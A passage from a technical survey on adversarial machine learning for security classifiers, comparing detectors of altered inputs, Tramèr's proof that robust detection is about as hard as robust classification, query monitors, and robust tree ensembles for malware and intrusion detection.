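Most of the alerting results so far come from tests in which the attacker did not try to avoid triggering the alert. Sceptics think this makes detectors look much better than they are. They point to detectors that failed once attackers targeted them, and to a proof that a reliable detector is about as hard to build as a robust classifier. Both come from research on images, where an attacker changes a picture slightly so that a neural network mislabels it.

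### Ten detectors tested again

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, using images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each detector relied on a supposed difference between altered and natural images.

| Detectors | Assumption | What the re-test found |
|---|---|---|
| Three with a second classifier | a neural network can learn to recognise traces of an attack | attackers needed changes about 10% larger on digits and at most 34% larger on photographs |
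| Three based on principal components | altered images contain minor patterns that natural images hardly use | no gain over a good ordinary network, and one detector flagged more than 90% of natural images |
| Two that compare distributions | altered images are statistically unlike natural ones | one missed even attackers who didn't know about it, and the other helped only on digits |
| Two that disturb the image or the network | a wrong verdict is unstable, so a small disturbance will change it | blurring the image gave no gain, but random changes to the network made attackers change photographs about five times as much |

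None of the ten detectors stopped an adaptive attacker. Even when the changes to photographs were five times larger, they were too small for a person to notice. The attacker didn't need the detector's exact parameters either. An attacker who trained a substitute on separate data succeeded 98% of the time against one of the detectors that used a second classifier.

One detector relied on an accident of the data. The digit images have a blank border whose pixels are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks happened to change those pixels. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the photographs had no such border. Another detector used the network to measure how typical an image was, but 80% of the altered photographs scored as more typical than the originals.

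When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector that makes random changes to the network, it still caught 60% of the altered images. Their second attack, with a better-chosen objective, evaded it 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defence.

Some of the detectors caught attackers who were unaware of them. Two of the second classifiers caught at least 98% of altered digits, and the randomised network caught 95% of altered photographs. But on photographs, those two classifiers had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks.

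### How to turn a detector into a classifier

Ten failures don't rule out a better eleventh detector. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that makes one harder to expect. Here, a detector is a classifier that can raise an alert instead of giving a label. Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of inputs x, with true label y, for which

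f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An alert counts as a success if the input was altered and as an error if it wasn't, so a detector can't do well by flagging every input.

The theorem says that any detector with a robust risk of β at distance ε yields a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 1 − β at distance ε/2. The classifier never raises an alert. It works as follows:

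1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it raises an alert, search the inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector labels, and copy that label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the gateway's detector uses one feature, scaled from 0 to 1. It labels files below 0.40 benign and files at 0.60 or above malicious, and raises an alert for anything in between. If an attacker can change the feature by at most ε = 0.2, the detector withstands every change to a malicious file at 0.65, because the attacker can lower the file only to 0.45, which triggers an alert.

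Now suppose the attacker lowers the file to 0.55, a change of ε/2. The detector raises an alert, so the new classifier searches from 0.45 to 0.65. In that range, the detector labels only files at 0.60 or above, and it labels them malicious. The classifier gives the attacker's file the same label, which is correct.

To prove that this always works, Tramèr assumes that the new classifier gets an altered input wrong and shows that the detector must have failed on the original. The table applies the proof's three cases to the file that moved from 0.65 to 0.55, with a different faulty detector in each row.

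| What the detector does | Why the new classifier may be wrong | How the detector has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 0.55 benign | it uses that label | a change of 0.10 fools it |
| Raises an alert at 0.55 but labels 0.45 benign | it may copy the label from 0.45 | a change of 0.20, from 0.65 to 0.45, fools it |
| Raises an alert everywhere from 0.45 to 0.65 | it has to guess | it raises an alert on the unaltered file at 0.65 |

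The second case holds because two steps of at most ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε. The third depends on distance being the same in both directions. The altered file is within ε/2 of the original, so the original is also within ε/2 of the altered file, and the search has to include it.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two errors, because neither can turn one valid word into the other. The receiver can also correct a single error by choosing the nearest valid word, so 010 becomes 000. A code that detects two errors can therefore correct one. In the analogy, the original inputs correspond to valid words and the attacker's changes to errors, so a detector that withstands changes of ε gives a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2.

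### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by raising an alert whenever another input within ε/2 of the current one would get a different label. With a threshold of 0.50 and ε/2 = 0.1, this gives the gateway detector from the example, which raises alerts from 0.40 up to 0.60.

If an altered file gets a wrong label without an alert, every file within ε/2 of it must have the same wrong label. One of these files lies halfway between the altered file and the original, so it is also within ε/2 of the original. The classifier was therefore not robust to changes of up to ε/2 in the original file.

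One drawback of this direction is that the detector may raise an alert on ordinary files that the classifier labels correctly, such as a harmless one at 0.45. Another is that it requires a halfway point between two files, and none exists when they differ only in one yes-or-no feature. The converse can therefore fail on much security data.

Both constructions may be too slow to use because they search a whole region for every input. This search is generally intractable for a neural network. For a tree ensemble, the search in the converse construction is the verification problem. Large-spread ensembles are quick to verify, so a defender who has one could run this kind of detector.

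Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because the construction needs no new training data, and a lack of data seemed to limit robust image classifiers more than a lack of computing power did. Robust training on the photographs could already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) later proved that detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification even when attacker and defender have limited computing resources. The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers. In a later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a generative task, under cryptographic assumptions,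 in which extra computation after seeing the input gives protection that no fixed model of limited size can match. Security classifiers choose between labels, so this exception doesn't directly help them.

### A check on published claims

Reviewers can use the theorem to judge a detector without attacking it. If a paper reports 75% robust accuracy with alerts at distance ε, that result implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at ε/2. Reviewers can compare this implied classifier with the best known robust classifier.

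Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors of altered images. Where a paper reported only error rates, he bounded the robust risk by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied that classifiers far more robust than any then known could exist, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough.

For example, results that Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 implied 75% robust accuracy on the photographs at an L2 distance of 1.45, while the best known classifier achieved 30%. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and had an ordinary error rate of 5%, which implied a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at half that distance achieved 10%. On digits, the same researchers allowed changes larger than the average distance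 from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

The mismatch doesn't prove that a particular detector fails, but most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. The mismatch disappeared where the reported robustness was mathematically proven. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

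The OC-score's average results are ROC AUCs, which don't give the error rates at a specific alert threshold that the check requires. With those rates, the check could work better for tree ensembles than for images, because exact verification can measure a competing classifier's robust accuracy instead of estimating it from attacks.

### What an alert costs

Robust risk with detection treats every alert on an altered input as a success, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. One detector of altered digits had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by this measure and flagged only 1.8% of unaltered images. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02, one-twentieth of the largest change allowed, was enough to trigger an alert. On a mail gateway, a weakness like this would let someone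 overwhelm analysts by making tiny changes to harmless files.

The researchers therefore penalise alerts, more heavily for smaller changes. They also generalised Tramèr's converse by letting the defender choose a narrower alert band. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, every ordinary file is at least 0.15 away from it, and the detector raises alerts only within 0.05 of it. The detector then labels files correctly after any change of up to 0.10. After larger changes, up to 0.20, it either labels them correctly or raises an alert.

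They built a practical version for neural networks, which checks whether a similar input would get a different label, and designed attacks to evade it. On the photographs, it withstood 57% of attacks that made changes no larger than those used in training, counting an alert as a successful defence. The best competing detector withstood 50%. When the changes could be twice as large, the figures fell to 22% and 15%. All the detectors were set to flag about 5% of the unaltered images that the classifier got right, so even the best one raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

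Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, did better by also training on the batch of unlabelled inputs that the model had to judge. Their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on the photographs, compared with 63.4% for a detector that did not see the batch in advance. They checked this result against Tramèr's theorem, and it was below the 79% ceiling implied by the best known classifier. But the method raised alerts on 21% of inputs, and it needs new training for each batch, which a gateway with seconds to decide would hardly have time for.

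Flagging more inputs also makes a classifier perform worse when nobody attacks. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for a two-class problem that a classifier can gain robustness by abstaining only if its ordinary performance gets worse, whichever inputs it abstains on.

### Files that grow but do not shrink

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply directly when attackers can add content easily but can hardly remove it. The distance from the original file to the altered one may then be short, while the distance back is very long. In the third case of the proof, the search around the altered file may therefore never reach the original. Searching backwards, through files that could be turned into the altered one, would include the original. But the second case would then fail, because the attacker may be unable to turn the original into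 the file whose label the classifier copies. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly require symmetry in their own theorem.

A small example shows that robust detection can be possible when robust classification is not. A harmless PDF has three images and no scripts, and a malicious one has three scripts and no images. Anyone can add up to six objects to either file but can't remove any. A detector that accepts only these two combinations and flags everything else is perfectly robust, because additions can't turn one file into the other. But adding three scripts to the first file and three images to the second gives them identical features, so no classifier can label both modified files correctly, even if the limit is three additions instead of six.

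This example assumes that someone alters the harmless file too. If attackers alter only malicious files, the defender can turn any detector into a classifier by labelling every file that triggers an alert as malicious. Altered malware that triggers an alert then gets the right label, and a harmless file that triggers one was already a false positive. This conversion works at the full budget, needs no search and doesn't depend on the distance measure.

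For evasion of a two-label security classifier, the sceptics' conclusion is stronger than Tramèr's theorem suggests, because a detector that withstands every change within the budget is already a robust classifier with the same false positive rate. The advantage of an alert is that a sandbox or an analyst can still clear a harmless file.

### Attacks outside the budget

The theorem concerns the worst change within a chosen budget. Many attackers never look for that change, and an alert can catch those who reuse an old tool or don't know the detector exists. Others send something entirely new instead of making a small change to a known file, and the theorem doesn't cover how well detectors handle such inputs.

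Abstaining provably helps in some of these situations. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an input any distance in feature space, but only along a random direction. A classifier that must always give a label will lose to this attacker almost half the time on nearly all inputs from at least one class. A classifier that answers only near known examples, and otherwise abstains, can resist the attack if the classes are well separated and there are many features, because a random line rarely passes close to an example of another class. Real attackers choose their direction, though, so this is a poor model of a malware writer who studies the detector.

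*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which an attacker can insert any number of arbitrary inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner is penalised for every wrong label and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an attacker's input. It never finds out which inputs came from the attacker.

How well it can do depends on whether it knows what normal data look like. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner who knows the distribution of ordinary inputs needs to make at most

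d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes in T rounds, with no more than two false abstentions on average. Here, d measures how varied the possible labelling rules are, and equals 1 for a threshold on a single feature. For such a threshold and a million inputs, the limit is 48 mistakes. Without the option to abstain, an attacker who chooses the inputs can keep forcing mistakes even on this simple task.

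If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the number of errors can rise sharply. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some sets of rules with d = 1, every learner's expected total number of errors grows at least as fast as √T. In the paper's construction, a million inputs would arrive in about 1,000 blocks. Each block looks like a plausible sample of normal data, but only one is real. The learner can't distinguish it from the others, so it risks either abstaining on the real block or making mistakes on the fake ones.

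This gives some support to defenders who invest in learning what is normal. But these guarantees assume that ordinary data keep the same distribution, that one of the candidate rules labels every input correctly, and that the learner receives correct labels as it learns. Blanchard and colleagues also cover learners who get no label after abstaining, but these learners must still receive the true label after each prediction, before the next input arrives. In *EMBER2024*, a benign label took at least 30 days.

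## Which defences hold when the attacker knows them

Supporters of robust trees and supporters of alerts disagree first about attackers who know the defence. Results like those described so far can't settle the disagreement, because the attackers differ too much between studies. Some researchers searched for the best attack on the finished model, while others tested a new alert against an existing attack and counted how often the alert fired.

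### A fair test

In a fair test, the attacker succeeds only with an input that gets a benign verdict and raises no alert. If f is the malice score with blocking threshold t, and a is the anomaly score with alert threshold τ, the attacker starts from a malicious input x and needs an x′ for which

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≤ t and a(x′) ≤ τ.

The attacker knows both scores and both thresholds. The defender sets the false positive rate of the whole system before the test, counting every benign input that either stage flags.

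The earlier ensemble of three one-split trees labels the input (0.65, 0.35) malicious. By the L∞ measure, the smallest change that flips this verdict lowers both features by 0.05. If the defender adds an alert for any input with x₂ at or below 0.3, a tester who reruns the old attack will trigger the alert every time. But an attacker who knows about the alert can leave x₂ alone and lower x₁ by 0.15, which flips the verdict without triggering it. The alert therefore triples the change the attacker needs, making the system safe for this input at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.15.

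The fixed false positive rate matters because any classifier catches more attacks if it is allowed to flag more benign files. If the classifier flags 0.5% of benign files and the alert flags another 0.5%, the tester should compare the two together with the classifier alone at a lower blocking threshold, where it also flags 1%. PDFrate's "uncertain" label caught exactly the files that a lower threshold would have caught.

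An attack may also fail only because its search was poor. One warning sign is that an attack with many steps does less damage than a simpler one. Rajhans and Khawarev saw this with a neural network on UNSW-NB15, a set of network traffic records. Averaged over a range of budgets, the network's accuracy was 71.3% under a single-step attack and 76.1% under a ten-step attack, which should have been stronger. They attribute this to the way the attack trims steps that would exceed the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.1, while the largest budget was 0.3. With steps of 0.05, accuracy fell to 67.9%.

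### Trees that only look robust

Weak tests overstate the robustness of tree models in particular. The ZOO attack estimates the slope of a model's score by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect. On boosted trees, most of these changes cross no threshold, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack cannot tell which way to change the features. It fails even if a slightly larger change would alter the classification.

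Rajhans and Khawarev measured this effect in July 2026 on phishing web addresses and three sets of network traffic. Two of their five attacks follow exact gradients, so they ran those only on the neural network. The other three need only a model's outputs, and they ran these on random forests and boosted trees (XGBoost). These three were ZOO, Square Attack (which tries random changes and keeps the damaging ones) and HopSkipJump (which uses only the predicted labels).

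The table shows their robustness index, which is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature:

RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, no attack | RI: ZOO | RI: HopSkipJump | RI: Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Boosted trees | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing addresses | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
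| UNSW-NB15 | Boosted trees | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Internet-connected devices | Boosted trees | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Internet-connected devices | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| Encrypted traffic | Boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| Encrypted traffic | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

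Square Attack, with 150 queries per input, reduced the index of the boosted trees on the phishing data to 0.362. A tester who used only ZOO would conclude that the same model was almost perfectly robust, and giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on that dataset. Across five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on boosted trees was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset.

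Even the Square Attack results are upper limits on robustness, since an exact search might find evasions that 150 random attempts missed. They also count harmless inputs that the attack made look malicious, so they don't measure the share of real attacks that would evade detection. The attacks could change every feature independently, whereas Zaro found ordinary trees robust when the attacker could change only some features.

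Rajhans and Khawarev then retrained the trees with extra examples altered by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the training set. On the phishing data, the boosted trees' index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and their ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But their index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so a team that tested only with ZOO would have concluded that the retraining did harm.

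The benefit was uneven. The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 0.184 to 0.340, which is still poor, and the phishing forest got worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. The main gains were also against the attack used in training. In 2015, adversarial boosting had strengthened trees against one kind of change but weakened them against others. Only a wider search would show whether that happened here.

An attacker who can't change the verdict may still change the explanation that an analyst reads. Rajhans and Khawarev used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its features, and measured how far these shares drifted under attack. Their stability index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for steadier explanations. On the phishing data under ZOO, it was 0.111 for boosted trees and 0.287 for the forest. The index compares each model's drift with its own maximum, so 0.111 means the boosted trees'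 average drift across the attack budgets was 89% of their largest. Even small changes that didn't affect the verdict therefore disturbed the explanations almost as much as large ones.

The index doesn't reliably rank models, though. On encrypted traffic under Square Attack, boosted trees scored higher than the forest even though their explanations shifted far more in absolute terms. The researchers also didn't test whether the shifts misled analysts, which is what matters when a person decides whether to dismiss an alert.

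*SHIELD-IDS* (June 2026) gives the flatness of tree scores as a main reason for adding boosted trees to an intrusion detector. Its system first uses an isolation forest to label unusual traffic malicious. It then smooths the remaining inputs by replacing each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the feature list, and takes a vote among six classifiers. The researchers attacked the neural network through its gradient and the random forest with ZOO. They left attacks designed for the full system to future work.

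On one dataset, the undefended neural network was 72.0% accurate under attack and the full system 84.5%. The paper reports this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is 12.5 points, or 17.4% of the original figure. An undefended support vector machine did better, at 86.5%. If the scores are averages weighted by class size, the support vector machine's precision and F1 match those of a model that gives every input the more common label, and the full system's scores imply that it got every input in the smaller class wrong. The full system would then have either missed every attack in the test or flagged every harmless input, depending on which class was smaller. These results don't support the claim that adding trees made the detector robust.

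### Recent tests of alerts

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) studied an attack that hides malicious traffic by changing only the time between packets. The target is an autoencoder that raises an alarm when it rebuilds traffic badly. The attacker knows the target's model type and features, and trains a substitute model to work out which timing changes to make.

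The researchers added two detectors. The first raises an alert when the timing fields account for at least 16% of the autoencoder's error. It caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered windows of traffic (99.7%) and flagged two of 39,058 unaltered windows. The second is a separate autoencoder trained only on timing. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows (98.6%) with one false alarm.

Both detectors monitor the one thing that this attack changes, and the attacker doesn't know they exist. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields might evade the detectors. The first detector also fell below its averages on traffic from one smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

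Another weakness of the second detector's result is that the researchers tested it on traffic they had saved to files. Saving rounds the packet times, which largely undoes the evasion, so the original autoencoder would probably have caught most of these attacks on its own.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, did test attackers who knew the defence. Their system for network traffic combines six classifiers, four of them based on trees, and calculates a suspicion score from three signals:

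S = α · H + β · D + γ · A.

H is the uncertainty of the combined prediction, D is the disagreement among the six models, and A is the distance from ordinary benign traffic. Each signal runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The system uses A to infer the likely kind of attack, then recalculates the score with weights suited to it. If H, D and A are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the general weights (0.163, 0.333 and 0.504) give a score of 0.28. Because A is below 0.5, the system treats the input as the result of a search for a small damaging change and switches to weights that emphasise disagreement (0.294, 0.452 and 0.253), which raises the score to 0.36.

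Across seven attacks that did not target the suspicion score, AMDS was 84.8% accurate, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary vote among the same six models. Much of the gain came from an attack that only adds random noise, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. On unaltered traffic, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%. The researchers set the alert threshold for a false positive rate of 10%, which would mean 20,000 false alerts a day at the mail gateway. On a second dataset, AMDS was no better than the ordinary vote, at 52.7% against 52.9%.

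Olukola and Rahimi then tried two adaptive attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Under the stronger one, they report 94.4% accuracy for AMDS and an attack success rate of 4.2%. But the ordinary vote, without alerts, was 95.8% accurate under the same attack. The 4.2% matches the ordinary vote's error rate, whereas AMDS was wrong on 5.6% of inputs. AMDS raised alerts on only 3.1% of the altered inputs, a lower rate than the 10% its threshold allowed on benign inputs.

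Neither attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signals may pull the attacker in conflicting directions. But the attacks also did little damage to the ordinary vote, which has no suspicion score to evade, so a weak search is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that testing two attacks is no guarantee.

### Alerts on the attacker's search

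A black-box attacker has to learn from the model's answers, and this gives the defender something else to monitor. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the search for an evasive input instead of the finished input. Its monitor stores each account's queries and compares every new query q with the k most similar earlier ones, q₁ to q_k. It raises an alert if

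(1/k) · [d(q, q₁) + … + d(q, q_k)] < δ,

where δ is the alert threshold. The attacks of the time sent long series of nearly identical images, so this average was unusually small.

Such a monitor can make a search much harder. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that two standard attacks on undefended image classifiers need between 20,000 and 35,000 queries. Its monitor recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones. An attacker who loses an account each time the monitor recognises the attack would need hundreds of accounts to finish one search.

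Similar queries can also be harmless, as when a security camera sends one frame after another. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence tends to follow a trend, whereas its confidence in successive camera frames should not. Their monitor collects at least 15 similar queries and applies a statistical test for this trend. On each of two image datasets, it flagged all 100 attack series and none of 300 harmless ones. On the small images, Blacklight, an earlier monitor that checks only similarity, flagged 197 of the 300 harmless series. When Lee and colleagues mixed attacks into a longer stream of larger images, their monitor's false positive rate averaged 6%.

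They also tested an attack that first probes the monitor and then adds enough noise to make its queries look unrelated. On the larger images, it defeated Blacklight in 35% or 55% of cases, depending on the underlying attack. It never succeeded against the new similarity check within 50,000 queries. This experiment covered only the similarity check, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to hide the trend in confidence.

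Malware is a harder case because attackers need fewer queries. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that 100 or fewer were usually enough to evade Android and Windows malware detectors that had other defences against evasion but did not monitor queries. The features in their data are yes-or-no values, so an attacker can change many at once and make a query look quite different from the last. Earlier monitors rely mainly on similarity between queries, and in most black-box tests against them, at least 60% of attacks still succeeded.

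MalProtect combines several warning signs. One is

(average distance between training programs − distance to the nearest earlier query) / average distance.

To detect attacks, the system scores how similar a new query is to an earlier one. If training programs differ in 40 features on average and the two queries differ in only four, the score is 0.9. Another sign of an attack is an unusual number of features shared with an earlier query, because an attacker has to keep the parts that make the program work. The system also checks whether a program has too many features and whether an autoencoder reconstructs it badly. A small model combines the scores. If the system detects an attack, it returns "malware", so the attacker can't tell an alert from an ordinary failure.

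MalProtect detected black-box attacks after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset, and at most about 20% of attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the classifier's training data. Its false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone. The most influential signal was the autoencoder's error relative to the training data, which depends only on the latest query. Much of the protection may therefore come from ordinary anomaly detection rather than from monitoring the attacker's sequence of queries.

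Rashid and Such also tested an attacker with full knowledge, who made smaller changes at each step and removed some features to make the queries look more normal. Success rates did not rise significantly, and sometimes fell. Rashid and Such suspect that the attack was removing the same benign features that had helped it fool the classifier. This suggests that the attack was poorly designed, and that a better one would choose changes by their effect on both the classifier and the warning signs.

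The length of the stored history also matters. MalProtect kept 10,000 queries, which would cover about 72 minutes at a gateway that handles 200,000 PDFs a day. An attacker who sent one query every 72 minutes would never have two in the history at once. At that rate, a search of 100 queries would take five days and one of 20,000 would take nearly three years, so monitoring similarity hinders long searches much more than short ones.

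Monitoring does nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the detector, and anyone can get a copy of antivirus software that runs on a home computer. An attacker who trains a substitute model elsewhere may need to send the real detector only the finished file. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) presents an attack that avoids repeated queries, which would leave a sequence monitor little evidence to detect. Account-based monitors are also limited because one person can use many accounts.

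A defender can also hinder an attacker's search by switching between models. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) does this for malware detection. Most of the attackers in its tests knew the training data and features but not which models the system used. Part of the protection may therefore have come from secrecy, and that part would be lost against an adaptive attacker who knew the models.

### The defences compared

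Exact verification can prove that changes within a set budget won't alter a classifier's decision, and a monotone classifier protects against padding. Both guarantees hold regardless of what the attacker knows. No anomaly alert described so far has a comparable proof for the complete system, and Tramèr's theorem suggests that such an alert would be about as hard to build as a robust classifier.

Testers can check alerts more strictly when the classifier and the anomaly detector both use trees. An isolation forest is a tree ensemble, and each leaf adds a fixed path length to the total. A tester could add the forest's trees to the exact evasion program, with a constraint that keeps the average path length above the alert threshold. The solution would be the smallest change that evades both stages, although the larger program might be slow to solve.

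No study in the table runs such a test or compares robust trees with anomaly alerts on the same data, at the same false positive rate and against an adaptive attacker. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani came closest in 2024 by comparing GROOT with two alerting methods on network traffic, but their attacker did not try to avoid the alerts.

| Defence | What the attacker knew | Did the attack target the defence? | Result | Cost on clean data |
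|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT trees (2020) | everything | yes, exact search | average robust accuracy 0.77, compared with 0.56 for ordinary trees | on web spam, a GROOT forest had accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.99 for boosted trees |
| Large-spread forest, malware (2023) | everything | yes, proof | robust accuracy 0.88, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary forest | accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 |
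| Cost-aware trees, spam links (2019) | everything, including the cost list | yes, exact search | evasion cost 10.6 times as much | false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Monotone trees, Windows malware (2018) | everything | yes, proof covering additions only | padding can't hide malware that the classifier detects | detection fell from 74.6% to 61.9% |
| Retrained boosted trees, phishing (Rajhans and Khawarev) | the model's scores | yes, limited random search | RI rose from 0.372 to 0.755 | accuracy fell by 0.1 points |
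| PDFrate's "uncertain" label, Contagio model (2016) | features, classifier type and training data | no | 33 of 100 altered files passed as confidently benign | benign files flagged rose from 0.24% to 1.66% |
| OC-score (2023) | the classifier | no | average ROC AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 | depends on the alert threshold |
| Ten image detectors (2017 re-test) | everything | yes | none stopped the attacker | varied; one flagged over 90% of natural images |
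| *SHIELD-IDS* | one of the six classifiers | no | 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for an undefended model | no separate figure for the full system |
| AMDS | everything | yes, two weak attacks | 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.8% without the defence | accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3% |
| Timing alerts (Bunzel and Siwakoti) | the main detector's type and features | no | caught 99.7% and 98.6% of altered windows | 2 of 39,058 and 1 of 1,342 unaltered windows flagged |
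| MalProtect | from answers only to everything | yes, one simple attack | at most about 20% of black-box and gray-box attacks succeeded, with no significant rise under full knowledge | false positive rate close to the classifier's own |
| Query monitor for images (Lee and colleagues) | the model's answers and the monitor's reactions | yes, but only its first check | no success in 50,000 queries | average false positive rate of up to 6% |
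| Robust trees and anomaly alerts, compared directly | not tested | not tested | no result in these studies | not tested |

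## Whether robustness to changed numbers carries over to real files and traffic

Supporters and critics of robust training also disagree about how much robustness to changed numbers helps against real attacks. Verifiers check changes to a list of features, but attackers change those features indirectly, by editing programs or sending packets.

### Why a box has the wrong shape

The EMBER features for Windows programs include a byte histogram, which gives each of the 256 possible byte values as a share of the file. These shares always add up to 1, but a box that lets each share rise by 0.01 contains a point where they add up to 3.56, which is impossible for a real file. Robust training still defends against that point, and may lose accuracy by doing so.

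The same box is also too small to cover some real edits. Suppose zero bytes make up 40% of a program, and an attacker doubles the program's length with content that contains none. Their share falls to 20%, which is 20 times the change the box allows. The shares of most of the other 255 byte values change too, along with the file size, the entropy and the string counts, so one edit can change hundreds of features.

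Researchers who want realistic tests edit the program itself, which *PhantomCall* (2026) notes keeps it runnable. They can't work back from a promising feature list to a file, so they use edits whose effects on the features are already known, as *REPLICANT* (2026) describes.

Proofs about numbers can still apply to real files. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects is possible only if a corresponding attack exists in feature space. A proof that rules out the feature-space attack therefore rules out the real one, as long as the verified region contains every feature list the attacker's edits can produce. The region can also include feature lists that no real file could have, which lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the proof. It is hard to define a region that covers every edit, because calculating all the side effects of an edit in advance is generally infeasible.

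### Training on changes that no file could have

Changing numbers is much faster than editing files. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, needed 0.002 seconds to make an evasive feature list for a malware detector and 45 seconds to make an evasive program. They tested whether training on such feature lists protects a detector against evasive programs.

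Robustness to changed numbers carried over to realistic attacks for a botnet detector, where the realistic attack changed traffic features within rules for valid traffic. It carried over only partly for text, and hardly at all for malware, however many examples with changed numbers the researchers added. They explain the difference by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an input. For malware, changing the numbers directly moved inputs in different directions from real edits, and much less far.

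*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports an even sharper divide. It tests a neural network detector that adapts to new Windows malware each month. One attacker knew the whole model and changed its input features within an L∞ limit. The other saw only the detector's scores and edited programs without changing what they did. Before any defence was added, the first attacker succeeded every time and the second succeeded in 13% of cases.

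Training against each attack reduced its success rate, to as little as 3.2% for changed features and 5.1% for edited programs with an acceptable loss of detection. But neither kind of training gave any protection against the other attack. The failure of models trained on changed features to stop edited programs matters more in practice, since an attacker has to deliver a program. Neither study used robust trees, so the results show only that protection can fail to carry over.

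### Thirty detectors and edited programs

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors that examine files without running them, all trained on the same programs from 2017 or earlier. It scored each detector from 0 to 1 on initial accuracy, accuracy on programs dated 2019 to 2022, robustness and speed. Both accuracy scores are F1 scores, and the overall score is the average of the four.

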